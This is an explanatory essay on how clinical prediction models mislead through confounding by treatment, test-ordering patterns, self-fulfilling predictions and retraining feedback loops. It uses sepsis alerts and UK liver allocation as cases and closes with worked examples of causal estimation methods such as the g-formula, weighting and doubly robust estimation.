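The search can find only distinctive shapes. Treatment that gradually intensifies as patients get sicker may flatten a curve without producing a jump or a peak. A yes-or-no variable such as asthma has no curve to search, so someone still has to judge whether the direction of its association makes sense.

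### When doctors order tests

The pneumonia model also predicted a lower risk for patients with no recorded value for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function. This is probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how common such clues are. They used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to predict who would be alive three years later. For each type of laboratory test, they compared how well the result and the timing (the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's last test of that type) predicted survival. For 174 types of test, the result or the timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of these.

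Of patients who had a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later. Survival was higher among patients with abnormal counts at 4 pm: 93.0% for low counts and 91.4% for high ones. Doctors seldom order a blood test in the middle of the night unless they are worried about the patient. Whether the patient was already in hospital explained only some of the difference.

Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models with one type of test at a time, and their data came from 2005 and 2006. The timing of a test might add less to a model that already includes diagnoses and medicines. But timing carries information about a doctor's unwritten impressions, and a model that relies on it could fail if the laboratory changed its schedule.

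Timing is also hard for an expert to check. A physician knows roughly how dangerous a high white cell count is, but has no medical basis for judging how dangerous 4 am should be. Even experienced researchers can mistake hospital routine for biology. The review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in the glucose levels of critically ill patients that researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work found that it arose at least partly because staff tested sicker patients more often.

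Filling in missing values doesn't necessarily remove information about which tests doctors ordered. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, one model estimated the missing laboratory results before another made predictions. The second model still had access to some of this information, so the researchers ran control analyses to measure how much it contributed to the predictions.

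### Errors that look right

People found the asthma, sodium and creatinine patterns because they were surprising, but a confounded effect can also look normal. At the second hospital in the theory section, half of the asthma patients got intensive care, and 15% of all the asthma patients died. In a model trained there, asthma would look moderately dangerous, as doctors expect, and nobody would have a reason to edit the curve. But if the hospital sent 1,000 of these patients home, their risk of death would rise to 25% and 100 more would die.

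A surprising effect can also be real, as in World B, where asthma itself may protect people. Editing the term would then remove useful information, and a reader can't tell from the curve which world it came from.

Experts can often think of several explanations for one pattern. The pneumonia model's predicted risk jumps at about age 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or that the jump may be an artefact of the model. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that the very old received less aggressive care. Wang and colleagues smoothed out the jump so that patients just below that age wouldn't miss care.

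Caruana and colleagues say their curves show correlations, although it is "tempting to interpret them causally". The curves depend on which other variables are in the model. According to "The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence", adding a missing variable closely correlated with asthma and retraining the model would probably make asthma appear dangerous. In the invented hospital, a variable for intensive care would have this effect, because people with asthma die more often than others with or without intensive care.

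Caruana and colleagues' other example, a model of which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, shows how easily a reader could mistake a sign of illness for a cause of readmission. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the six largest contributions all came from drugs given during the previous stay. Together they multiplied the predicted odds of readmission by more than four. Several were cancer treatments, and one was ondansetron, which relieves nausea from chemotherapy. The patient probably had advanced cancer, so withholding ondansetron would not keep them out of hospital. The mistake would be harder to spot with a less familiar drug.

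That model also had more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting them by their contribution to each patient's predicted risk, since usually fewer than 100 matter for any one person. This makes individual predictions easier to read, but a harmful term that lowers the predicted risk for a small group could go unnoticed unless someone checks those patients.

Developers often explain an opaque model's predictions with methods such as SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from each input. *DNAMite* (2024) describes these methods as inexact and prone to approximation bias, whereas the curves of an additive model are the model itself. An explanation of an opaque model may therefore misdescribe what the model does. Even an accurate explanation describes only associations in the training records.

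*A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) gives an example from outside medicine, in which readable models of energy gave substantial weight to a personnel variable that had no causal link to the outcome. Personnel was correlated with size, which confounded the relationship. A reader could see exactly how the models used the variable and still draw the wrong conclusion about what to change. Models that followed a causal graph left personnel out, but their explanations depend on the graph being correct.

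### Explanation or validation?

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that explaining medical models matters less than validating them for their intended use. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Convincing explanations have also misled them. Many surgeons preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed otherwise.

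In London's view, the pneumonia model correctly predicted who would die under standard care, and the mistake was expecting it to show who needed that care. Treatment affected every patient's outcome, not just the outcomes of those with asthma. London therefore wants developers to specify the decision a model is for, test it on that decision, including in prospective trials against usual care, and discourage other uses. Requiring readable models could harm patients if those models were less accurate, and could encourage people to mistake associations for causes.

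The formula from the theory section supports London's point about treatment, which means that editing a few surprising terms leaves the other predictions uncorrected.

The argument about accuracy is weaker for data like the Pittsburgh records, where the readable model did at least as well as the alternatives. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana said that the trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility no longer holds for tabular data. But he accepts that additive models do worse than deep networks on raw signals such as images and speech, where London's objection still applies.

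The two sides agree that a model's correctness depends on its use. Caruana, too, would accept the unedited pneumonia model for an insurer but not for hospital admissions. They differ mainly over what should happen before anyone uses a model on patients. Caruana objects to relying on validation because ordinary tests give higher scores to models that learn the wrong patterns. London's standard is more demanding, but meeting it requires the outcomes of decisions made with the model, which means exposing patients to it. Reading the model first makes it possible to remove some dangers before a trial begins.

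That is a good case for inspection as an early check, but Caruana goes further in his talks, saying that experts must be able to understand and edit a model before anyone uses it. There is little evidence that this makes patients safer. Wang and colleagues showed that physicians could find and change suspicious patterns, but left measuring the edits' real-life effects to future work. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which favours readable models, treats it as an open question whether additive models can help people identify missing confounders such as special treatment for asthma.

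Researchers have also tried using language models to inspect a model's graphs, which could help when there are too many for people to read. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024) describes giving GPT-4 the pneumonia model one graph at a time and asking it to find surprising patterns. This has the same weakness as asking a doctor to do it, because a confounded effect isn't surprising when it has the expected sign.

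Researchers need models with known faults to find out how much an inspector misses. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a test that plants such faults, including effects in the wrong direction, sudden steps and errors in particular subgroups. The language model can only query the prediction model, and its instructions don't mention planted faults. It must also estimate the probability that each unexpected relationship would hold in patients randomised later. A similar test could plant effects in the right direction but much too small, the errors experts are most likely to accept.

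## Observation after deployment: when outcomes expose the error and when they hide it

An error that inspectors miss can still be discovered once doctors act on the model, because patients then get different treatment and their outcomes change. Whether anyone notices the error depends on its direction.

If a model wrongly predicts a low risk and doctors withdraw care, more patients die than it predicted. The asthma model from the theory section predicts a 6% death rate, but 25% of the asthma patients would die if the hospital sent them home. About five of the first 20 sent home would die. If the model were right, the chance of five or more deaths would be less than 1%. Monitoring could therefore expose the error after about five deaths, about four of them avoidable.

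To see this, the hospital would have to follow patients up at home, because records like Pittsburgh's, which ended at discharge, would show no deaths among the patients sent home. The hospital would also have to look at asthma patients separately. Over the same period it would treat about 180 other patients, of whom about 20 would die anyway, and four extra deaths in a total of 25 would not stand out.

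Monitoring is even slower when the outcome takes months to appear. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking an earlier outcome as a warning sign, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival.

The opposite error is harder to notice. If a model predicts a poor outlook and doctors withhold treatment because of it, the patient's death seems to confirm the prediction. Such a prediction is self-fulfilling because it leads to decisions that make it come true.

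### Withholding treatment from the patients it helps

Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to spare patients with end-stage cancer the side effects of unnecessary radiotherapy. The centre decides to keep radiotherapy for the patients likely to live longest, so its researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But these were the patients radiotherapy was helping, because fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

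Some invented figures illustrate what the centre would see. Of 200 patients, half have fast-growing tumours and half have slow-growing ones. Among patients with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive for six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it. Among those with slow-growing tumours, 80% survive for six months either way.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
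| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Total deaths | 70 | 100 |
| AUC of the model | 0.66 | 0.80 |

When treatment is withdrawn from the group with the worse prediction, thirty more people die and the AUC rises from 0.66 to 0.80. For a model that gives only two different predictions, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the better prediction and the share of deaths that occurred among people with the worse one. These shares are 80/130 and 50/70 before the withdrawal, and both are 80/100 afterwards. The AUC rises because the model already ranked the two groups correctly, and withdrawing treatment doubled the gap between their death rates from 30 percentage points to 60.

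Calibration does change, because the model still predicts 50% survival for fast-growing tumours but only 20% of these patients survive. Among the first 20 such patients, about 16 would die instead of the predicted 10. If the prediction were correct, 16 or more deaths would occur less than 1% of the time. A centre that checked calibration would soon see that something had changed, but van Amsterdam and colleagues note that researchers assess calibration much less often than discrimination.

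Because the model's prediction is just the old survival rate, checking it against new outcomes is only a before-and-after comparison. If survival falls, the cause may be the model, another policy that changed at the same time, or a trend that was already under way.

Doctors sometimes withhold treatment because they expect it to be futile. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to prevent overtreatment of patients with a poor outlook. This example isn't evidence that the score has harmed anyone, but the score could be harmless only if treatment does little for those patients.

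### What a change in AUC means

The cancer centre is one case of a more general result. That result applies to the simple setting from the theory section, with one yes-or-no variable and an old policy of treating either everyone or no one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also assume that doctors now follow the model's threshold exactly, treating only one of the two groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same.

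If treatment never lowers survival in either group, and doctors reserve it for patients with the better predicted outlook, the AUC can't fall after deployment. This is true even when the new policy takes an effective treatment away from one group, as at the cancer centre.

Because only one group's treatment changes, a higher AUC means that the gap between the groups has widened. Either the group with the better outlook has improved or the group with the worse outlook has deteriorated. The old treatment policy determines which:

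| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

A falling AUC can therefore be a sign of better care. Suppose another cancer centre that has never offered radiotherapy starts giving it only to patients with fast-growing tumours. If survival rates are the same as in the earlier example, this change saves 30 lives and lowers the AUC from 0.80 to 0.66. A manager who judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it.

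In simulations with a range of treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme effects. They recommend using their table only to judge whether a deployed model has done harm, not to evaluate new ones. Even for that purpose the table is a rough guide, because most hospitals treated some patients and not others before the model was deployed, and the proof doesn't cover that situation.

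They also object to regulators' plans for monitoring because, as they read it, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency focuses on predictive performance. A regulator that relied on the AUC would approve of the first cancer centre and worry about the second.

### Models that stay calibrated

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a separate result about calibration. Let p be the share of a group that gets treatment before the model arrives, p′ the share afterwards, and d the amount by which treatment raises survival. Then:

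change in the group's survival = (p′ − p) × d

For fast-growing tumours this is (0 − 1) × 30, a fall of 30 percentage points. If a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after deployment, each group's survival equals the same prediction both times, so survival hasn't changed. The right-hand side must then be zero, which means that either the group's treatment stayed the same or the treatment makes no difference to its survival. They conclude that a model that remains calibrated is not useful for treatment decisions.

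That conclusion is too strong when treatment has other effects, because the theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. If the cancer centre had stopped radiotherapy for slow-growing tumours instead, survival would have stayed at 80% and the model would have remained calibrated, but 100 people would have avoided the side effects.

The proof also requires each prediction to correspond to a single group of patients. In a model with many variables, patients with the same predicted survival can respond differently to treatment. Withdrawing it might harm some and help others by the same amount, in which case the model would still appear well calibrated even though outcomes had changed.

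### Retraining on records the model has shaped

Developers often deal with poor calibration by updating the model on recent records. At the cancer centre, this would remove the only warning. A model retrained on the new outcomes predicts 20% survival for fast-growing tumours and 80% for slow-growing ones. It is perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 0.80, so it looks better than the original on both measures. It also gives the centre even more reason to withhold radiotherapy.

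A held-out test would not expose the error, because the new records contain nobody with a fast-growing tumour who had radiotherapy. The evidence that half of these patients used to survive exists only in the old records, which a developer might discard as out of date.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the same process with ECMO, a form of life support. In its hypothetical example, doctors offer ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Doctors therefore stop offering ECMO to such patients, more of these patients die, and a model retrained on the next five years of records predicts a 0% chance. If ECMO improved in the meantime, nobody would find out whether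 it could now save them.

Predictions may stabilise after repeated updates, and Perdomo and colleagues have studied mathematically whether they do. Stable predictions can still be harmful. The cancer centre's predictions would stabilise at 20% and 80% after one update, and the 30 extra deaths would recur with every 200 patients.

Balcarcel and colleagues also describe a loop that runs the other way. Suppose a model predicts that a patient with sepsis will soon have dangerously low blood pressure, so doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, a steroid. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure never drops and the prediction looks like a false alarm, so the model appears less accurate as treatment becomes more successful. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, call these responses "confounding medical interventions" because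 they change the outcomes that researchers later use to judge the model.

Retraining on those outcomes can create a new error like the asthma rule. Suppose that 40% of patients with a certain warning sign would develop low blood pressure without prompt treatment, compared with 10% of other patients. The alerts lead to prompt treatment, which reduces the 40% to 5%. A model retrained on these records will learn that the warning sign lowers the risk. If the hospital then stops treating these patients promptly, the rate returns to 40%, and a later round of retraining may correct the error.

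Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often clinicians act on a model's recommendations. If they usually do, and the predicted events rarely happen, the apparent errors may be cases where the clinicians prevented the event. This measurement would help but wouldn't be conclusive, because a model that exaggerated the risk would produce much the same record. There is also little guidance on how to update a model safely once it has begun to influence care. Both of Balcarcel and colleagues' examples are hypothetical, so they show how a feedback loop could work but not how often one occurs.

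### Sepsis alerts in use

The best evidence from systems in use concerns alerts for sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals use a sepsis model from Epic Systems, an American health-records software company. The model recalculates each patient's risk every 15 or 20 minutes, and a high score can trigger an alert.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the first version on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them. In about 85% of those stays, clinicians had already ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. Kamran and colleagues took the first such order as a sign that someone already suspected it, and measured how well the model did with progressively earlier cut-offs:

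| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

So when a warning would have been most useful, the model was no better than guessing. One of its inputs was whether the patient had been given antibiotics, which means part of its apparent skill came from clinicians who had already recognised the illness.

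But reliance on clinicians probably explains only some of the drop, because less information is also available early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Moving the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first order also lowered this model's AUC by nine points, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a 15-point fall for Epic's model.

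A more favourable explanation for a low AUC is that the alerts were preventing sepsis. Van Amsterdam and colleagues raise this possibility for an earlier evaluation of the same model, but it seems unlikely to explain the Michigan results. Kamran and colleagues point to a previous study that left out the stays in which an alert could have fired and found similar accuracy. They also cite Burgin and colleagues, who found that patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when the model was in use.

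The first version also did badly in two county emergency departments in 2023. It caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window, with a median warning time of zero minutes, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*.

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied it across 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems just after it went into use. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the criteria for sepsis and 0.80 to 0.90 before clinicians acted, so the large drop that Kamran and colleagues found had almost disappeared. When the model flagged a case early, it was a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians.

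These figures may be too favourable, because an alert can influence who counts as having sepsis. Under the definition that Wong and colleagues used, a patient counts only if they had a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order these for a patient whose organs are already failing for some other reason, that patient may enter the data as a correct prediction. A patient with sepsis whom both the model and the doctors missed does not count as a case, so the miss is not recorded as an error.

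Wong and colleagues found that the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change when the hospitals switched to the second version, which is some reassurance. But the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version, which may have affected the earlier rate.

A silent test, in which clinicians don't see the scores, avoids part of this problem. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran one on the second version at nine hospitals, reported in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Across 198,494 visits, the AUC was 0.89 using the same definition of sepsis as Wong and colleagues. It was no lower when they counted only predictions made before the first blood culture or the first antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate test. The lactate restriction also raised the area under the precision-recall curve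 from 0.24 to 0.38, so it probably changed which patients they were comparing as well.

The silent test suggests that the second version's accuracy doesn't depend on its own alerts, but it can't show what would happen if clinicians began to rely on the alerts. A doctor who trusts the system might examine patients with low scores less carefully. Some of those patients would then go untreated, and their cases would not be counted.

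None of these studies measured whether the alerts changed how many patients died. Kamran and colleagues warn that false alarms could lead to unnecessary antibiotics and divert attention from patients the model missed. These harms are plausible, but the study documented only poor accuracy.

### A reversed risk factor in the allocation of livers

There are few documented cases of a reversed risk factor harming people in practice. The Pittsburgh team noticed the asthma rule before anyone used it on patients, and the cancer and ECMO examples are hypothetical. This scarcity is only weak evidence of safety, because a hospital that monitors the AUC could mistake a harmful self-fulfilling prediction for a success.

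The closest case comes from the UK's scheme for allocating donated livers, which began in March 2018. For each patient on the waiting list, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) estimates survival over the next five years with the liver on offer and without a transplant, then subtracts the second estimate from the first. The patient with the largest difference gets the first offer.

Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, pointed out that the scheme implausibly predicted longer survival on the waiting list for patients with liver cancer than for otherwise similar patients without cancer. Longer predicted survival without a transplant means a smaller predicted benefit from one, so the scheme rarely allocated livers to patients with cancer in its first three years.

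The cause probably differed from the one behind the asthma rule. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain that the scheme used separate models for patients with and without cancer, fitted to different sources of data. The patients in the cancer data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Both models were readable, but neither had a term for cancer that a reader could have recognized as wrong, so the problem appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both.

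Part of the low priority may also have been justified. According to a reader's comment under the essay, Raj and colleagues defended the score by arguing that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme as a whole has saved more lives than the regional system it replaced. The documented harm is that one group of patients seldom received livers, but it is much less clear how many of them died as a result.

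The number of offers going to patients with liver cancer revealed the problem, rather than accuracy scores. According to NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the committee monitoring the scheme became concerned about this number, and in November 2019 the scheme's advisory group agreed to review these patients' access to transplants. NHSBT updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, almost three years later. In May 2023 it also manually set the term for whether a patient was in hospital to zero in the non-cancer models.

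Counting who gets treatment can give a warning before outcomes do. At the cancer centre, the count would show radiotherapy for fast-growing tumours falling from 100 patients to none, months before the survival figures came in. But it couldn't show whether the change was harmful, because that depends on what radiotherapy does for those patients.

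## Causal estimates from the same records

To judge whether a change in treatment does harm, a hospital needs to know how the treatment affects the patients who lose it. Researchers can sometimes estimate this from old records that show who got the treatment and why, by comparing the same patient's estimated risk with and without the treatment.

### Stating the question

Before fitting such a model, developers have to specify the treatment, the time of the decision and the outcome. For pneumonia, they might ask how likely a patient now in the emergency department is to die within 60 days if given ordinary care, and how likely if sent to intensive care. The time of the decision matters because the model can use only what doctors know by then. The treatment also needs a duration, since "no statins" could mean none today or none for ten years.

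A prediction can be useful without answering a question like this. In *Precision psychiatry*, Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) defend ordinary prediction models against a claim that non-causal ones may be "futile at best". One example is OxMIV, which estimates the risk that a person with severe mental illness will commit a violent offence within a year. Someone with a high score is at high risk despite current care, so clinicians might offer more frequent follow-up or treatment for substance misuse. If that help works on average, it makes sense to offer it first to the people at highest risk.

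This defence is strongest when doctors are deciding whether to add care. A high score suggests that current care isn't enough, but patients with low scores may still need the care they're getting, as the asthma rule showed. Van Geloven and colleagues object that even when adding care, a doctor can't tell from the score how much the extra treatment would help. Seyedsalehi and colleagues accept that deciding whether to treat, or which treatment to use, requires causal methods.

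### Restoring the sign

Consider a new invented hospital that records how severe each patient's pneumonia is on arrival. It treats 1,000 people with asthma and 1,000 without. Half of those with asthma have severe pneumonia, compared with 30% of the others. Under ordinary care, 10% of mild cases and 40% of severe cases die, with or without asthma. Intensive care halves both risks. Doctors mostly reserve it for severe cases, but they are more cautious with asthma patients, who fare as follows:

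| Patients with asthma | Mild | Severe | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in ordinary care | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| Deaths in ordinary care | 40 | 20 | 60 (13.3%) |
| Number in intensive care | 100 | 450 | 550 |
| Deaths in intensive care | 5 | 90 | 95 (17.3%) |

Intensive care looks harmful because most of the patients there were severely ill. Asthma looks protective because 15.5% of asthma patients die, compared with 18.0% of the others. Only 65 of the patients without asthma went to intensive care. Asthma looks even more protective among patients in ordinary care, where 13.3% of those with asthma die, compared with 18.2% of those without it.

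**Standardisation**, or the g-formula, begins with an outcome model that estimates the risk for each combination of asthma, severity and treatment. It then averages those risks over the severity of all the asthma patients, not just those who got the treatment in question. With X for asthma, S for severity and D for treatment, the formula is:

P(Y(d) = 1 | X) = Σₛ P(Y = 1 | X, S = s, D = d) × P(S = s | X)

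This gives patients with asthma a risk of 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25% under ordinary care and 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5% under intensive care. For patients without asthma, the risk under ordinary care is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 19%. Both estimated differences now have the right sign. Intensive care lowers the risk, and under ordinary care patients with asthma are at higher risk than patients without asthma.

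**Weighting** gets the same answer without an outcome model. It needs the probability that each patient would get the treatment they got, and counts each patient as one divided by that probability:

P(Y(d) = 1 | X) = average of [ 1(D = d) × Y / P(D = d | X, S) ] among patients with the same X

Here 1(D = d) is 1 for patients who got treatment d and 0 for everyone else. Among asthma patients, 80% of mild cases got ordinary care, so each of those patients counts as 1.25 patients. Only 10% of severe cases got ordinary care, so each of those counts as 10. The 40 deaths among mild cases given ordinary care become 50 and the 20 among severe cases become 200, for a total of 250 deaths in 1,000 patients, or 25%.

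In real records, severity is a mixture of many measurements, and a model of either the outcome or the treatment may have the wrong form. **Doubly robust estimation** uses both. It starts with the outcome model's prediction, m, and corrects it with the weighted errors of that prediction, where e is the probability of getting treatment d:

P(Y(d) = 1 | X) = average of [ m + 1(D = d) × (Y − m) / e ] among patients with the same X

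If the outcome model ignores severity, it predicts a 13.3% risk of death for every asthma patient in ordinary care. That means about 53 deaths among the 400 mild cases, 13 too many, and about seven among the 50 severe cases, 13 too few. After weighting, these errors add 11.7 percentage points, bringing the estimate back to 25%. If the outcome model is right but the treatment probabilities are wrong, the errors average zero and the estimate is still 25%. If both models ignore severity, the estimate stays at 13.3%.

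In this example, the developers use severity to train the model, but the finished model's only required input is whether a patient has asthma. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2023) allows for this because the variables that explain treatment are often missing when someone later uses the model.

### What has to be true

All three methods assume that the records contain every important cause of both treatment and outcome. If this hospital had not recorded severity, each method would return the misleading 13.3% and 17.3%. Recording severity only as "mild" or "severe" might not be enough if doctors send the worst of the severe cases to intensive care.

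They also assume positivity, meaning that every kind of patient sometimes gets each treatment. This barely holds here, because only 50 severe asthma patients received ordinary care. Each counts as ten patients in the estimate, so one more death among them would raise it by a percentage point. Without these patients, an outcome model could still produce an estimate by extrapolating from mild cases or from people without asthma, but the reader couldn't tell from the number that it was extrapolated.

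Finally, the treatment must be well defined, so that a patient's recorded outcome is the one they would have under the treatment named in the model. "Intensive care" might mean a ventilator in one hospital and close observation in another. "Ordinary care" might mean a ward in the records, when the actual decision is whether to send people home, as it was in Pittsburgh. The assumption also fails if one patient's treatment affects another's outcome, for example by taking the last bed. Boyer and colleagues expect hidden versions of a treatment to be common in electronic records, which often contain little detail about what patients received.

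### Why treatment is not just another input

A simpler approach is to give an ordinary model the treatment as an input, then switch that input from "yes" to "no". In the invented hospital, this works if severity is also an input. With only asthma and treatment as inputs, the model predicts 17.3% with intensive care and 13.3% without.

According to van Geloven and colleagues, switching the treatment input is valid only if the other inputs remove all the confounding, none of them is a consequence of the treatment, and selection into the data hasn't distorted the association. Developers usually choose inputs for accuracy, so they would meet these conditions only by luck. The PREDICT equations, which made blood-pressure medication look harmful, fail the first condition.

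Adding inputs can also cause the problem. Researchers used the OpenSAFELY platform to model covid-19 deaths among more than 17 million adults in the UK, and current smokers appeared to have a lower risk than non-smokers. They warned against a causal reading, but policymakers at first took smoking to be protective, and France almost left smokers out of its shielding policies. A likely explanation is that the model included lung disease, which smoking causes. It therefore compared smokers with non-smokers who had the same lung disease, which hid the harm smoking does through the lungs. Non-smokers with lung disease may also be more likely to have another weakness, such as a genetic one, that makes covid-19 more dangerous.

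Selection can distort advice in the same way. The developers of a model that predicts head and neck cancer, built on UK Biobank volunteers, suggested that dentists could use it to discuss smoking, drinking, diet and exercise with patients. Better-off people were more likely to volunteer, and people with certain biological risks may have been too. If so, lifestyle and cancer could be associated among the volunteers for reasons unrelated to the effect of changing lifestyle. The selection is more obvious in EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery. Some have suggested using it to decide whether to operate, but its data include only patients who had surgery.

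Developers can instead take the treatment's effect from elsewhere, usually from trials, and fix it in the model. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* compares the two options using records of four million people in the UK. Its example is Jane, an imaginary 65-year-old with type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. An ordinary model estimates her ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease at 17.7% with blood-pressure medication and 15.3% without. With the effect fixed, the estimates are 12.8% with medication and 17.3% without. Medication now correctly lowers the predicted risk, but the size of the reduction depends on the imported effect being correct for people like Jane.

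### Treatment that changes over time

Suppose Jane starts the medication and returns three months later with a blood pressure of 120. The model with the fixed effect now estimates her risk on treatment at 11.1%, down from 12.8%, although the drug has had only its expected effect. The model counts the benefit twice, through the treatment and through the lower blood pressure. A model that uses her pre-treatment blood pressure at every visit avoids this inconsistency and estimates her risk at 13.0% with medication and 17.5% without it on both occasions.

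Repeated decisions also make adjustment harder. If a doctor starts medication whenever blood pressure is high, this year's blood pressure influences later treatment, so an analyst has to adjust for it. But it also reflects earlier treatment, so ordinary adjustment removes part of the benefit the analyst wants to measure.

The g-formula can handle this by simulating each patient's blood pressure and outcome one step at a time, with the treatment held fixed. Weighting instead follows people only while they keep to the treatment plan, and counts those who remain more heavily to make up for similar people who left it. If people like Jane have an 80% chance of staying untreated at each of three visits, about 51% stay untreated throughout, so each person who does counts as nearly two. Both methods need repeated measurements of the treatment and of the reasons for it. Seyedsalehi and colleagues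 point out that these are often missing.

### Testing a prediction about care that most patients didn't get

Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, cite a review of 13 studies that predicted patients' outcomes under different interventions. None had tested how well its predictions performed, and the usual tests don't work because each patient's outcome is observed only under the treatment they received.

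Keogh and van Geloven weight the test data as well. They keep only patients who followed the treatment plan in question and weight them to represent everyone. To check calibration, they compare the average prediction with the weighted death rate. For the AUC, they weight each pair of patients by the product of the two patients' weights.

In the invented hospital, one model predicts the observed risks, 15.5% with asthma and 18.0% without. Another predicts the risks under ordinary care, 25% and 19%. Their AUCs depend on the test:

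| Patients in the test | Observed-risk model | Ordinary-care model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Ordinary care, unweighted | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary care, weighted | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Only the weighted test prefers the model that is right about sending people home.

Boyer and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation where the goal was to predict outcomes without treatment. On recorded outcomes, an ordinary regression had a mean squared error of 2.9 and a weighted regression had 5.5. A weighted test gave 3.6 for the ordinary regression and 1.0 for the weighted one, which matched their true errors without treatment. The weighted test was also accurate for models with the wrong form, so researchers can use it to check an existing model not designed for causal questions.

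Boyer and colleagues' real example is less clear-cut. They used data on 4,149 eligible people from an American heart study to predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease if people took no statins. They trained the models on half the data and tested them on the other half. The ordinary model had the lower squared error on recorded outcomes (0.069 against 0.072), while the statin-free model did slightly better on the doubly robust test (0.087 against 0.090). But the size of the estimated errors depended on the method. For the ordinary model, weighting alone gave 0.109 and an outcome model alone gave 0.086. If the models of treatment and outcome were both correct, all the methods should give the same estimate on average, so Boyer and colleagues suspect that at least one of those models was wrong.

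Keogh and van Geloven applied their test to 43,190 people on the American waiting list for a liver. They predicted each person's chance of dying, or of leaving the list because of worsening health, within three years. The predicted chance averaged 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. The predictions without a transplant ranked patients fairly well, with an AUC of 0.78, but the predictions with a transplant ranked them only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.55. An allocation scheme that subtracts one prediction from the other, as the British one does, would therefore be much better at identifying patients in danger without a transplant than patients who will do well with one.

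These scores depend on the same assumptions as the models. If the invented hospital had no record of severity, the weighted test would put asthma patients' risk of death under ordinary care at 13.3%, when the true risk is 25%. A model that predicted 13.3% would then look perfectly calibrated. Keogh and van Geloven broke the assumptions in some of their simulations, and the weighted scores became biased, as expected. In 58 of 64 comparisons, they were still closer to the truth than unweighted scores from the same patients, so weighting can be worth doing even when imperfect.

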